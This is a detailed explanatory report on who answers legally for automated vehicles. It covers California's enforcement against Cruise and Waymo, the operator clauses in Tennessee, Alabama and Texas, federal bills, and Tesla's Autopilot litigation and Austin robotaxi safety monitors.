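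San Francisco can fine the owner of a badly parked car without knowing who drove it, so it can also fine the owner of a driverless car. According to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in the city between January 2025 and 17 July 2026 and had to pay $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. It received 4,178 of them in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026. These figures do not account for any growth in Waymo's fleet, so they cannot prove that the fines failed, but there is little sign that fines alone changed the company's behaviour.

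The DMV can instead threaten a company's permit. A DMV spokesman, Groveman, told the Miami Herald that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". A company could pay a fine and carry on, whereas the DMV can keep its cars off the road until the company fixes the software. Unlike a ticket to a human driver, one correction can also reach every car in the fleet.

Until 2026, though, the DMV had few options short of taking the permit away, and it rarely used that power. By the Assembly's count, it had acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. Pony.ai's test car hit a central divider and a traffic sign in October 2021 after small rounding errors in its software shut the driving system down.

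### Cruise

In August 2023, days after another state agency allowed Cruise to run its robotaxis commercially around the clock, the cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to stop the service altogether, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet.

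The human driver who first hit the pedestrian was the obvious person to blame for the collision, but not for the Cruise car dragging her afterwards. No one was in the car to get out and look under it. The rules then required a link that gave remote staff the car's location and status and let them talk to passengers. A year later, AB 1777 added a requirement that a remote human be able to immobilise the car.

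This power probably would not have saved the pedestrian from being dragged. Even at low speed, a car travels twenty feet in a few seconds, and in that time a remote worker would have had to see the images, understand that a person was under the car and send the order to stop. A car that stayed still after a collision until a human released it would have been a better safeguard. Remote staff must now be able to keep a stopped car from moving, but the testing rules do not require the car to wait for their permission.

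The DMV suspended Cruise's permits later that month. Officials cited the crash and also alleged that Cruise had misrepresented it by pausing the video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained its permission to operate without a human driver. General Motors stopped funding the company, and the robotaxi service did not return.

A fine for a traffic offence could not have had that effect, and the DMV did not need to identify a driver first. But the case does not clearly show whether permits make cars drive better, because the alleged concealment weighed heavily in the decision. A company that had been candid about the same crash might have kept its permits. The agency had also known about Cruise's blockages for weeks and had found only a voluntary remedy for them.

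### The freeway ban on Waymo

The 2026 rules give the DMV the intermediate measures it lacked in 2023. It can reduce a fleet, confine it to certain roads, hours or weather, or require a person in the car. It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a permit, but can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish.

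It made that finding against Waymo in November. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A Waymo car had also tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, applying the ban to both its deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

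This is good evidence for the permit approach. The department acted within six days, before anybody was hurt, and it left Waymo's service on ordinary streets alone. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market where it offered them, including those outside California, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Tickets of $115 each would have been very unlikely to have that effect.

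But the ban also came late. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. It was also the second time that year that Waymo had halted freeway rides in the state over safety. A human who kept driving into roadworks would have received tickets and points on a public scale. Waymo can have the ban lifted by giving the DMV data showing that the problem is fixed, and it can demand a hearing. But neither the company nor a police officer filling in a notice can work out from the rules how many violations would lead to another ban.

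## American states that name the software or its owner as operator

California's Vehicle Code always treats a person or company as the operator, even if they only switched the system on. Several other states have deeming clauses that make the software itself the driver or operator while it controls the car. The effect of these clauses depends on who is legally responsible in the software's place. Tennessee, Alabama and Texas each assign that responsibility differently, and none of the three assigns it in every case.

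### The 2016 letter to Google

Treating software as a legal driver has a federal precedent. In November 2015 Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that later became Waymo, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new vehicles, how those standards applied to a car that no human could drive. Many of the standards assume a driver, for instance when they specify what the driver must be able to see or reach.

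Google had described its system as an artificial-intelligence "driver", a computer built into the car. In its reply of 4 February, NHTSA (2016) agreed to interpret "driver" in the standards as that system rather than any of the occupants.

The interpretation concerned only federal rules on how manufacturers build cars. It did not affect state traffic law or decide who pays after a crash. The transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, called it significant but added that manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met federal standards, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016). One standard requires a foot control for the brakes, which Google could not satisfy by treating the software as the driver. For requirements like this, Google needed an exemption or a new rule.

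Tennessee and Texas passed their clauses the following year. Whether or not their legislators had the letter in mind, they applied the same idea where it has greater consequences, to traffic offences and, in Tennessee, to compensation for the injured.

### Tennessee: a defence for the owner

The Tennessee Code's *Liability for accidents involving an ADS-operated vehicle* (2017) treats an engaged ADS as "the driver or operator of the motor vehicle" for determining whether the vehicle's owner or lessee is liable for injury, death or property damage, and who is liable for traffic violations.

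Suppose a family in Nashville sends its self-driving car to pick up a relative, and the car runs a red light and injures a cyclist. If a human had been driving, the cyclist would claim against the driver, and the driver's insurer would probably pay. Here the driver is the software, which has no money or insurance. The owner can reply that, under the clause, they were not driving. The owner's insurance may not pay either, since liability cover generally pays only what the policyholder owes. The cyclist then has to bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer, or show that the owner was careless in some other way, perhaps by ignoring a warning to replace a sensor.

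The clause is about the software, but in practice it mainly protects the owner. The same section does not change product liability law or the common law, the rules that judges have built up in past cases. The law firm WSHB, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Evolution of Liability*, describes this as fitting automated vehicles into existing doctrines rather than creating a new body of law. That is accurate, but those doctrines worked fairly well for accident victims partly because there was usually an insured driver to sue.

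The owner is protected only if the ADS is fully engaged and "operated reasonably and in compliance with manufacturer instructions and warnings". If the manual tells owners to clean the cameras before every trip, an owner who skips this once may lose the protection, and the clause does not require that a dirty camera caused the crash. The manufacturer therefore writes part of the test for the owner's liability, although the two would probably be opponents in a dispute over who should pay.

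Tennessee's clause covers only high or full automation, roughly SAE levels 4 and 5. Below that, the Tennessee Code's *Scope of chapter* (2017) holds the driver to the same laws as the driver of a conventional car. The state's definition seems to exclude driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, because the Tennessee General Assembly's *SB 151* (2017) defines an automated driving system as technology that drives "without any supervision by a human operator". The Drive's *Automated Driving Systems Are Considered People in Tennessee* suggested that the definition might include it.

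The Drive's headline was literally correct, however. The 2017 act added an engaged ADS to the traffic code's definition of a "person", so a rule about what no person may do on the road also binds the software. But in April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law under which, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, a software program or any type of machine. Legilist's *SB 837* (2026), a summary of the companion bill, adds the word "generally", which leaves room for exceptions. A court would probably treat the traffic definition as an exception, since judges usually let a specific rule stand beside a general one. The new law is even less likely to affect the liability clause, because that clause uses the words "driver or operator" and does not depend on the software being a person.

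### Alabama: four kinds of operator

Alabama's general clause is newer and more cautious. In the Alabama Code's *Operator of an Ads-Equipped Vehicle* (2024), the ADS "shall be deemed to be the operator" when three conditions hold:

1. It is engaged and solely responsible for the driving task.
2. The vehicle's owner or operator is running and maintaining it as the manufacturer intended.
3. The vehicle has not issued a request to intervene.

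Alabama's clause applies "for purposes of" the state's chapter on automated driving and for assessing compliance with traffic law. This wording keeps it out of most compensation claims, which the Alabama Code's *Liability for a Traffic Accident Involving an Ads-Equipped Vehicle* leaves to existing state, federal and common law. An Alabama owner therefore lacks the explicit defence that a Tennessee owner has. The clause could still help an owner indirectly, because courts often treat a broken traffic rule as evidence of negligence and the owner can argue that the software broke it.

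The phrase "unless the context otherwise requires" also limits these definitions. Legislators use it so that a court can set a definition aside where it would produce nonsense. An ADS cannot show a police officer its licence or fasten a seat belt, so a judge can read such rules as meaning a human. But nobody can be sure which rules the phrase affects until a judge has considered them.

Alabama's chapter makes both the software and the company the operator of the same robotaxi. When a business runs a car with no conventional driver, the Alabama Code's *Traffic accidents involving ADS-equipped vehicle operated without human driver* (2024) deems the owner to be the operator. The owner must also be able to pay at least $1 million per accident for deaths, injuries and property damage to others. This rule probably prevails over the one naming the software because it is more specific, and a court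 could rely on the phrase "unless the context otherwise requires" to reach that result.

For trucks, a separate law, the Alabama Code's *Automated Commercial Vehicles* (2019), treats the owner, or the lessee of a leased truck, as the operator under traffic law. A section listed in the Alabama Code's *Automated Commercial Motor Vehicles and Teleoperation* (2025) treats a remote driver as the operator. Whether the operator is the software, a company, a lessee or a remote driver thus depends on the kind of vehicle and who uses it. These rules are untidy, but the arrangement for businesses helps an injured person because it names a defendant and requires that defendant to have money.

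Alabama's third condition is a problem for people in level 3 cars, because the software stops being the deemed operator as soon as the car sends a takeover request. The clause does not name a successor. Ordinary traffic law would presumably return the role to the person at the wheel, but the clause gives that person no time to react first. Uber's test car in Tempe alerted its safety driver a fifth of a second before impact. If a level 3 car in Alabama sent its request that late, the software would no longer be the operator when the car hit somebody. A court could find that the human did nothing wrong in so short a time, but it would have to rely on general law.

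### Texas: from the owner to the software

The original 2017 version of the Texas Transportation Code's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* considered the owner of the automated driving system to be the operator "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic law, even if the owner was not in the car. Because of the word "solely," a cyclist suing for injuries could not use the clause to prove that the owner had been the operator.

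The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, in force since 1 September 2025, made the software the operator in place of the owner. An engaged automated driving system is now "the operator of the vehicle, including for purposes of assessing compliance" with traffic law. Tickets for a commercial driverless service still go to the company that holds the state's authorisation, and tickets for other vehicles go to the owner.

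The change makes little difference to a police officer writing a ticket. It may matter more in civil court, because the act now says "including" where it used to say "solely". The software may therefore be the operator for other purposes too, which the act does not list. An owner sued by a crash victim could cite the new wording much as a Tennessee owner would cite Tennessee's. A judge might answer that the legislature only meant to reorganise traffic enforcement, but the text better supports the owner's reading.

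The act defines the software as the operator, but it also makes it an offence for a person to "operate" a driverless vehicle commercially without authorisation. A company charged with this offence could argue that it did not operate the vehicle. A court would almost certainly reject this, because otherwise nobody could commit the offence, but an exception for context like Alabama's would have prevented the argument.

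A more serious gap affects level 3 cars. Texas defines an automated driving system as level 3 to level 5, so the software is the operator of a level 3 car while it drives. But the rule on tickets covers only an "automated motor vehicle", which the act defines as one capable of level 4 or 5. If a level 3 car speeds while its software is driving, the operator cannot pay a fine, and Texas law does not name a person to receive the ticket. The person in the driver's seat could reasonably object that they were not legally operating the car. The gap appears to be an oversight that one more defined term would fix, and it may affect few people because carmakers are retreating from level 3.

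Texas relies on the authorisation holder for robotaxis and driverless trucks. Companies need authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run vehicles commercially without a human driver. This applies to Tesla's service in the state when nobody drives. Companies get authorisation largely by making written statements, for example that the vehicles can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system fails. The department must approve any complete application. Companies must also give the state's public safety department a plan that tells emergency crews how to deal with the vehicles.

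According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the department can revoke a company's authorisation or restrict its operations. It acts more slowly on safety grounds than California, which barred Waymo from its freeways within six days of an incident. The Texas department must find that a vehicle is unsafe and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must then give the company notice and a reasonable time to correct the fault, and a suspension takes effect only after a final decision. If the company requests a hearing and the state does not hold one within 60 days of that decision, the authorisation is automatically reinstated. However, the department may suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork.

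### Who answers for the software

The table sets out what each state's clauses provide while the software is driving. "Existing law" means ordinary negligence and product liability claims.

| State and vehicle | Operator | Who gets a traffic ticket | Who pays an injured person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, levels 4 and 5 | Software, if the owner follows instructions | Nobody named | Existing law, but the owner is not the driver |
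| Alabama, private car | Software, on three conditions | Nobody named | Existing law |
| Alabama, driverless car run by a business | Owner | Presumably the owner | Existing law, and the owner must be able to pay $1 million |
| Alabama, automated truck | Owner or lessee | Owner or lessee | The operator clause does not decide |
| Texas, levels 4 and 5 | Software | Owner or authorisation holder | The operator clause does not decide |
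| Texas, level 3 | Software | Nobody named | The operator clause does not decide |

Owners keep some duties even when the software is the operator. In Texas the owner must register and insure the vehicle, and the act applies the insurance rules for ride-hailing drivers to robotaxis themselves. After a crash with a driverless car in Alabama, the owner or a representative must promptly call the police, and the car must stay at or near the scene. Texas places its crash duties on the vehicle itself, anyone acting for it or any human driver, although a vehicle cannot be punished for leaving the scene. In Tennessee, according to The Drive, the ADS is not responsible for making sure that children wear seat belts, a duty that falls on human drivers.

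Prosecutors could no longer use offences that only an operator can commit, but they could still use general ones such as negligent homicide, the charge Arizona brought against Rafaela Vasquez. They would then have to prove that a particular person was criminally careless, for instance an engineer who released an update knowing that it failed to detect pedestrians. That is much harder than proving that someone at the wheel ran a red light.

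### Making the manufacturer the operator

A separate Texas bill, HB 5117, would have gone further than any of these clauses by treating the manufacturer of an engaged ADS as the operator when determining liability in a collision. It did not become part of the law on vehicle operators. The current section, the Texas Transportation Code's *VEHICLE OPERATORS* (2017), does not include the manufacturer, and its published history lists SB 2807 as the only amendment.

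William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, propose a fuller version of this idea, in which the law would recognise a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. A court would ask whether a competent and careful human would have driven as the software did, and if the software fell short, the manufacturer would be responsible for its negligence. They also address the handover problem in Alabama's clause by proposing that a person asked to take over should have at least ten seconds before becoming liable.

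Their proposal would make the Nashville cyclist's case much simpler. In a product liability claim, the cyclist usually has to show that the software was defective, which may require experts to study its code, its training and the alternatives its designers rejected. A cyclist with a broken wrist could easily spend more on this than the claim is worth. The cyclist would mainly have to show that the computer driver ran the red light, as in a claim against a human driver. The manufacturer would be a named defendant with the means to pay, and would have a reason to fix the software.

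Opponents of special liability rules reply that courts have adapted negligence and product liability law to earlier technologies and can do so again once they have seen real cases. A legislature that writes detailed rules now may misjudge where the risks lie. If manufacturers had to pay for crashes caused by careless owners, they would charge more for vehicles that may prove safer than human drivers, and people might keep driving themselves for longer. Tennessee and Alabama broadly took this side by leaving liability to existing law.

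These are good reasons to be wary of fixing the amount of damages in advance or making manufacturers pay regardless of fault. They are weaker against the computer-driver proposal, which keeps the familiar negligence test and still requires the victim to prove bad driving. Tennessee also changed existing law by removing the owner as a possible driver without substituting another defendant who could pay. That gives the state a stronger reason to name the manufacturer than it would have had if it had done nothing.

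### The federal SELF DRIVE Act

A discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), dated 5 January, contained a similar clause in brackets, under which an ADS "shall be considered to be the driver of a vehicle" while engaged. Drafters often use brackets for wording they have not yet agreed on. The bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced on 5 February, H.R. 7390, omits the clause.

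Losing the sentence probably matters less than it seems to. It was among definitions that applied only to a few sections of federal vehicle safety law, so it would not obviously have made the software the driver in traffic court or in a claim for damages. The introduced bill also deals directly with the problem that had limited the 2016 letter to Google. It would stop federal standards from requiring manual controls for a human driver in a vehicle designed only for driverless use, provided that an occupant could order the vehicle to stop safely and then get out. Regulators would then not need to decide who the driver is before approving a car without a brake pedal.

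H.R. 7390 would stop states from banning the sale of an ADS whose manufacturer had developed a safety case, and from requiring separate crash reports. But it expressly preserves common-law liability and state authority over traffic laws and insurance, so the deeming clauses in Tennessee, Alabama and Texas would very likely survive, along with their differences. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, says the draft would be the first federal statute dedicated to autonomous vehicle safety.

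The bill has struggled to win support from both parties. A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, and Representative Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, withdrew her co-sponsorship and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In June the Energy and Commerce Committee still had no bipartisan agreement, and its leaders hoped to add the bill to a large highway funding package (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026).

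That package, the BUILD America 250 Act, includes rules for driverless trucks. Only the House transport committee had passed it, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. Its approach to human roles is almost the reverse of treating the software as the operator. Time a person spends monitoring an automated truck would count as driving time under the rules that limit truckers' hours, even though the software is driving. People who monitor or remotely drive the trucks would have to be in the United States, whereas California accepts foreign licences for remote staff. A level 3 truck would need a qualified person in the driver's seat.

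These provisions barely address who is liable after a crash, but they do take into account how tiring it is to watch a machine, which Arizona's rules did not do for Vasquez. In mid-July the committee's chairman, Sam Graves, said the package would not reach the House floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek 2026, *Graves*). Congress had until 30 September to renew the highway programmes. Any of these bills not enacted by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

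## Tesla: supervising owners and robotaxi safety monitors

Tennessee, Alabama and Texas name the software as operator only when it is an ADS, so their clauses do not apply to a Tesla owner who lets the car steer. Tesla sells its consumer software as driver assistance. Autopilot, the older system, keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also handles city streets. Both count as level 2, so the person at the wheel remains the driver even when the software does most of the driving.

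The owner's role has stayed the same, but the work has changed. An owner using Autopilot in 2019 still had to brake for red lights and stop signs, whereas an owner using Full Self-Driving mostly watches the car do it. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that non-highway roads made up 42 percent of Full Self-Driving miles in Tesla's October 2026 safety report, up from 36 percent in the November 2025 report. It also counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026. In each crash, a human driver was the first person who could be held legally responsible.

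### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

Shortly after midnight on 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was heading west on a Los Angeles freeway in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Where the freeway ends at a street in Gardena, the car continued at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were in the Civic.

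Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving partially automated driving. The charging documents did not mention Autopilot. Prosecutors did not need to mention it, because a person using driver assistance has the same legal status as any other driver.

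Some of the evidence against Riad came from Tesla. Courthouse News' *Judge orders trial in Tesla autopilot manslaughter case* describes the preliminary hearing, where Tesla engineer Eloy Rubio-Blanco testified that Riad had switched on Autopilot about 20 minutes before the crash and set its speed to 77, then 78, then 75 mph. Sensors showed his hands on the wheel, so the car gave him no warning to pay attention. He did not brake or steer before the impact.

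The prosecutor, Brandy Chase, argued that anyone behind the wheel has to pay attention and that Riad had done nothing to avoid the other car. His lawyer, Arthur Barens, replied that Riad had not been drinking or taking drugs and would have received a speeding ticket if there had been no crash. Barens also disputed the red light, for which the prosecution relied on a witness because the video was too blurry. Both sides argued about how careless Riad had been, and neither seems to have suggested that the car was driving.

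Riad pleaded no contest in June 2023. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but the judge gave him two years of probation. According to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*, the terms included 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work for the state transport department or a similar body, 100 hours of community service and a hospital and morgue programme. He risked four years in prison if he broke the terms. The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) reported that Lorena Ochoa, Alcazar Lopez's spouse, thought the sentence too lenient and also blamed Tesla.

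In December 2023 the court ordered Riad to pay the families more than $23,000 in restitution. On the same day, Tesla recalled over two million vehicles, almost all those it had sold in the United States, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023). The recall followed a two-year NHTSA investigation of crashes that included Riad's, and was meant to fix the system for keeping Autopilot's users attentive. Riad's inattention was therefore treated as a crime and left him with a criminal record, while Tesla's failure to prevent such inattention was treated as a defect that the company had to fix with a software update.

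Don Slavik, a lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family, said that limiting Autopilot to controlled-access highways would probably have prevented the crash. That is plausible, since the system would at least have had to return control to the driver where the freeway ended. Ford and General Motors already confined their comparable systems mostly to such roads, and used infrared cameras to check that drivers were watching. Tesla's design choices would not have been much of a defence for Riad, because a driver can be grossly negligent in a badly designed car. Both families sued Tesla as well as Riad.

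### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide the blame, as a federal jury in Miami did in August 2025 over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S along Card Sound Road in the dark, with Autopilot on and his foot on the accelerator. He was talking on his phone, dropped it and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign, crossed a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had stopped there. Benavides died and Angulo was severely injured.

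McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who went on to sue Tesla. They argued that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways:

1. McGee could switch it on along Card Sound Road, which was outside its operational design domain. Tesla could have used geofencing, a limit based on the car's location, to prevent this.
2. It checked for hands on the wheel rather than using a camera to check that the driver was watching.
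3. The car neither warned McGee about the parked SUV nor braked for it, although its software had detected it.

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent.

Two years earlier, a California jury had cleared Tesla in the first trial over a death linked to Autopilot. Tesla's lawyers blamed "classic human error" and showed the jury testimony that the driver had been drinking before the crash, Fortune (2023) reported. The plaintiffs' lawyer blamed a faulty steering command. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Benavides was also the first case whose victim was outside the car. Jurors may find it easier to let the consequences of a driver's choice fall on the driver than on a bystander. But the two trials also involved different alleged defects, so they do not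 show a change in how juries see the driver's role.

### How the court calculated the award

The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which was $20 million more than their lawyers had requested. It assigned $70 million to Angulo and $59 million to the Benavides family. Tesla owed only its 33 percent share, or $42.57 million. McGee's share was the other $86.43 million, which few private drivers could pay. When a jury assigns most of the fault to the human driver, the victims may therefore never collect most of their damages.

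The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. These applied only to Tesla, so the division of fault did not reduce them, and Tesla's total came to about $243 million. Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, and the two sides disagree about which compensatory figure to use. Three times the full $129 million is far above the jury's punitive award, but three times Tesla's $42.57 million share is $127.71 million. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) gave the example of a defendant one percent responsible for losses of $300,000, who would owe $3,000 in compensatory damages but, on the plaintiffs' reading, up to $900,000 in punitive damages. Tesla also argued that when compensatory damages are this large, the US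 Constitution does not allow punitive damages to exceed them.

| What the appeal court could decide | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold the judgment | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Apply the cap to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Limit punitive to the compensatory amount | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| Remove punitive damages | $42.57m | None | $42.57m |
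| Reject Tesla's liability | None | None | None |

Tesla would pay less than the settlement offer only in the last two cases, unless the court also cuts the compensatory damages, as Tesla asked the trial judge to do.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the whole award in February 2026 and found that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, Electrek reported. They asked the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

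The punitive damages look like the most vulnerable part of the award. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter, and in 2025 a state appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in *Banner*, another Autopilot case. Tesla calls the evidence in the two cases materially identical. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, told a Bloomberg podcast that she thought the jury was punishing Tesla for covering up crash data. Judge Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, so Tesla attached a transcript of the interview to its motion.

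Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), which supports Tesla, makes a weaker argument against the punitive damages, that the jury held McGee primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages of responsibility do not measure how badly each party behaved, and a company that contributed a third of the cause of a death can still have behaved recklessly.

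### Does a warning make the human responsible?

Tesla's main defence was that McGee knew he was responsible for driving. Before he could use Autopilot's steering, he had to accept a notice about its limits, and a reminder to pay attention appeared each time he switched it on. In the last 75 seconds before the crash, the car sounded one alert and displayed four more. One was a warning that the car would not brake while his foot was on the accelerator. McGee testified that controlling the car was his responsibility and that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road.

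Tesla argued that because McGee ignored its warning, bad wording could not have caused the crash. It also argued that the industry's standards left drivers to decide where to use a level 2 system. The second argument reads too much into SAE International's scale, which is not a legal test. McGee can be classed as the driver under the scale, but that does not mean nobody else contributed to the crash.

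The plaintiffs' answer depended on what Tesla could foresee about people who had accepted such notices. Autopilot had previously locked McGee out for keeping his hands off the wheel. A driver who keeps triggering the lockout is evidence to the manufacturer that warnings alone are not working. The hands-on check was also a poor test of attention. It registered McGee's hands throughout the last 20 seconds before his crash, while he was looking for his phone, and it registered Riad's as he drove off the end of a freeway. Riad never received the warnings on which Tesla relies. NHTSA later found that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for the wide range of conditions in which they could use it.

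Better designs existed in 2019 but were rare. By Tesla's account, only four cars used a camera to watch the driver, and of more than 70 models with driver assistance, only one, a Cadillac, had geofencing, which limits where the system can be used. Tesla says the Cadillac is a poor comparison because its drivers could take their hands off the wheel. Hands-free driving may explain why Cadillac needed the limit first, but it does not explain why Tesla's drivers would stay attentive without one.

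The braking claim is harder to defend. Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have produced dangerous false alarms. The software that detected the SUV was running in "shadow mode", which collected data and could not control the car. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a driver who is pressing the accelerator would not expect the car to override the pedal, which seems right. In a more recent crash in Texas, a Tesla driver also pressed the accelerator, this time fully, and drove into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that pressing the pedal had overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

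The disagreement about McGee is over whether he would have reached for the phone if the car had not been steering for him. Tesla calls that speculation, and drivers of ordinary cars also reach for dropped phones. But people tend to do this more when a machine seems to be handling the task, and geofencing would have left McGee steering for himself on that road. Nobody can prove what one driver would have done on one night, and the jury was not unreasonable to assign Tesla a third of the fault.

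Marketing played a smaller part than design. McGee had not heard or read the statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the plaintiffs showed the jury. Judge Bloom still admitted Musk's general remarks about Autopilot, because one of Florida's tests for a defect depends on how safely an ordinary consumer would expect the product to perform. She did not admit his predictions about fully self-driving cars. Tesla replied that Musk had also said Autopilot did not respond to stop signs, the relevant limit on Card Sound Road.

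Other courts have disagreed about Tesla's marketing. *Mendoza* was a lawsuit over the death of a driver whose Model S hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed. Tesla settled the case confidentially in September 2026, before a jury trial. In a separate case in December 2025, however, a federal appeals court ruled for Tesla against investors who had sued over similar claims. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the judges took Musk to mean that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it, and that they noted Tesla had asked for a "fully attentive driver".

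The rulings are compatible because investors and car buyers have different reasons for relying on what a company says. Together with Benavides, they suggest that a clear warning protects Tesla well against the claim that it lied about who was driving, but less well against the claim that it built a system people would predictably stop supervising. Britain's 2024 Act deals with part of the problem earlier by restricting how companies may market driver assistance.

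### The monitors in Tesla's robotaxis

In June 2025 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, with no one in the driver's seat. An employee whom it called a safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat, without a steering wheel or pedals. Monitors could use the touchscreen to stop the car in its lane or make it pull over. Riders' videos showed monitors keeping a thumb on the door-release button, apparently as a faster way to stop the car. Monitors could therefore prevent some collisions but could not steer around anything.

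Under the Texas rule then in force, the owner of the automated driving system, Tesla, was the operator for traffic offences. The law gave the safety monitor no role, and the monitor was closer to a passenger, answerable only under general criminal law.

| Service | Where the employee sat | What they could do | Legal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, from June 2025 | Front passenger seat | Stop the car or make it pull over | None; Tesla was the operator |
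| Austin motorway trips, from September 2025 | Driver's seat | Steer and brake | Depended on how the software was classified |
| San Francisco Bay Area, from July 2025 | Driver's seat | Steer and brake | Driver |
| Austin, by August 2026 | Apparently not in the car | Any help came from a distance | Software was the operator |

In September 2025 Tesla moved its Austin monitors into the driver's seat for trips that used motorways. This gave them the same controls as Rafaela Vasquez had in Uber's test car, but they may not have had her legal position, because the Texas rule naming the software as operator took effect that same month. The person at the wheel was the driver if Tesla was running supervised driver assistance, but was not the operator if Tesla was running its robotaxi software as an ADS, and a police officer at the roadside would have had to ask Tesla which it was.

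In the San Francisco Bay Area, the driver was clearly the Tesla employee at the wheel. Tesla lacked the permits that California requires for carrying the public in driverless cars, so it used a permit for ordinary chauffeured rides, and the employee supervised Full Self-Driving as a private owner would. The employee could receive a ticket for an illegal turn the software had made, while a Tesla employee watching similar software from the passenger seat in Austin could not.

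Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla was removing the monitors from its Austin cars, but this took longer than he implied. In August, data from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that logs the vehicles, suggested that the whole Austin service was running without them, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) also reported this only as a possibility. Tesla said on 3 September that its robotaxis had driven more than a million miles without supervision, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). This steep increase is consistent with the tracker data, which suggested that most of the cars had only recently stopped using monitors.

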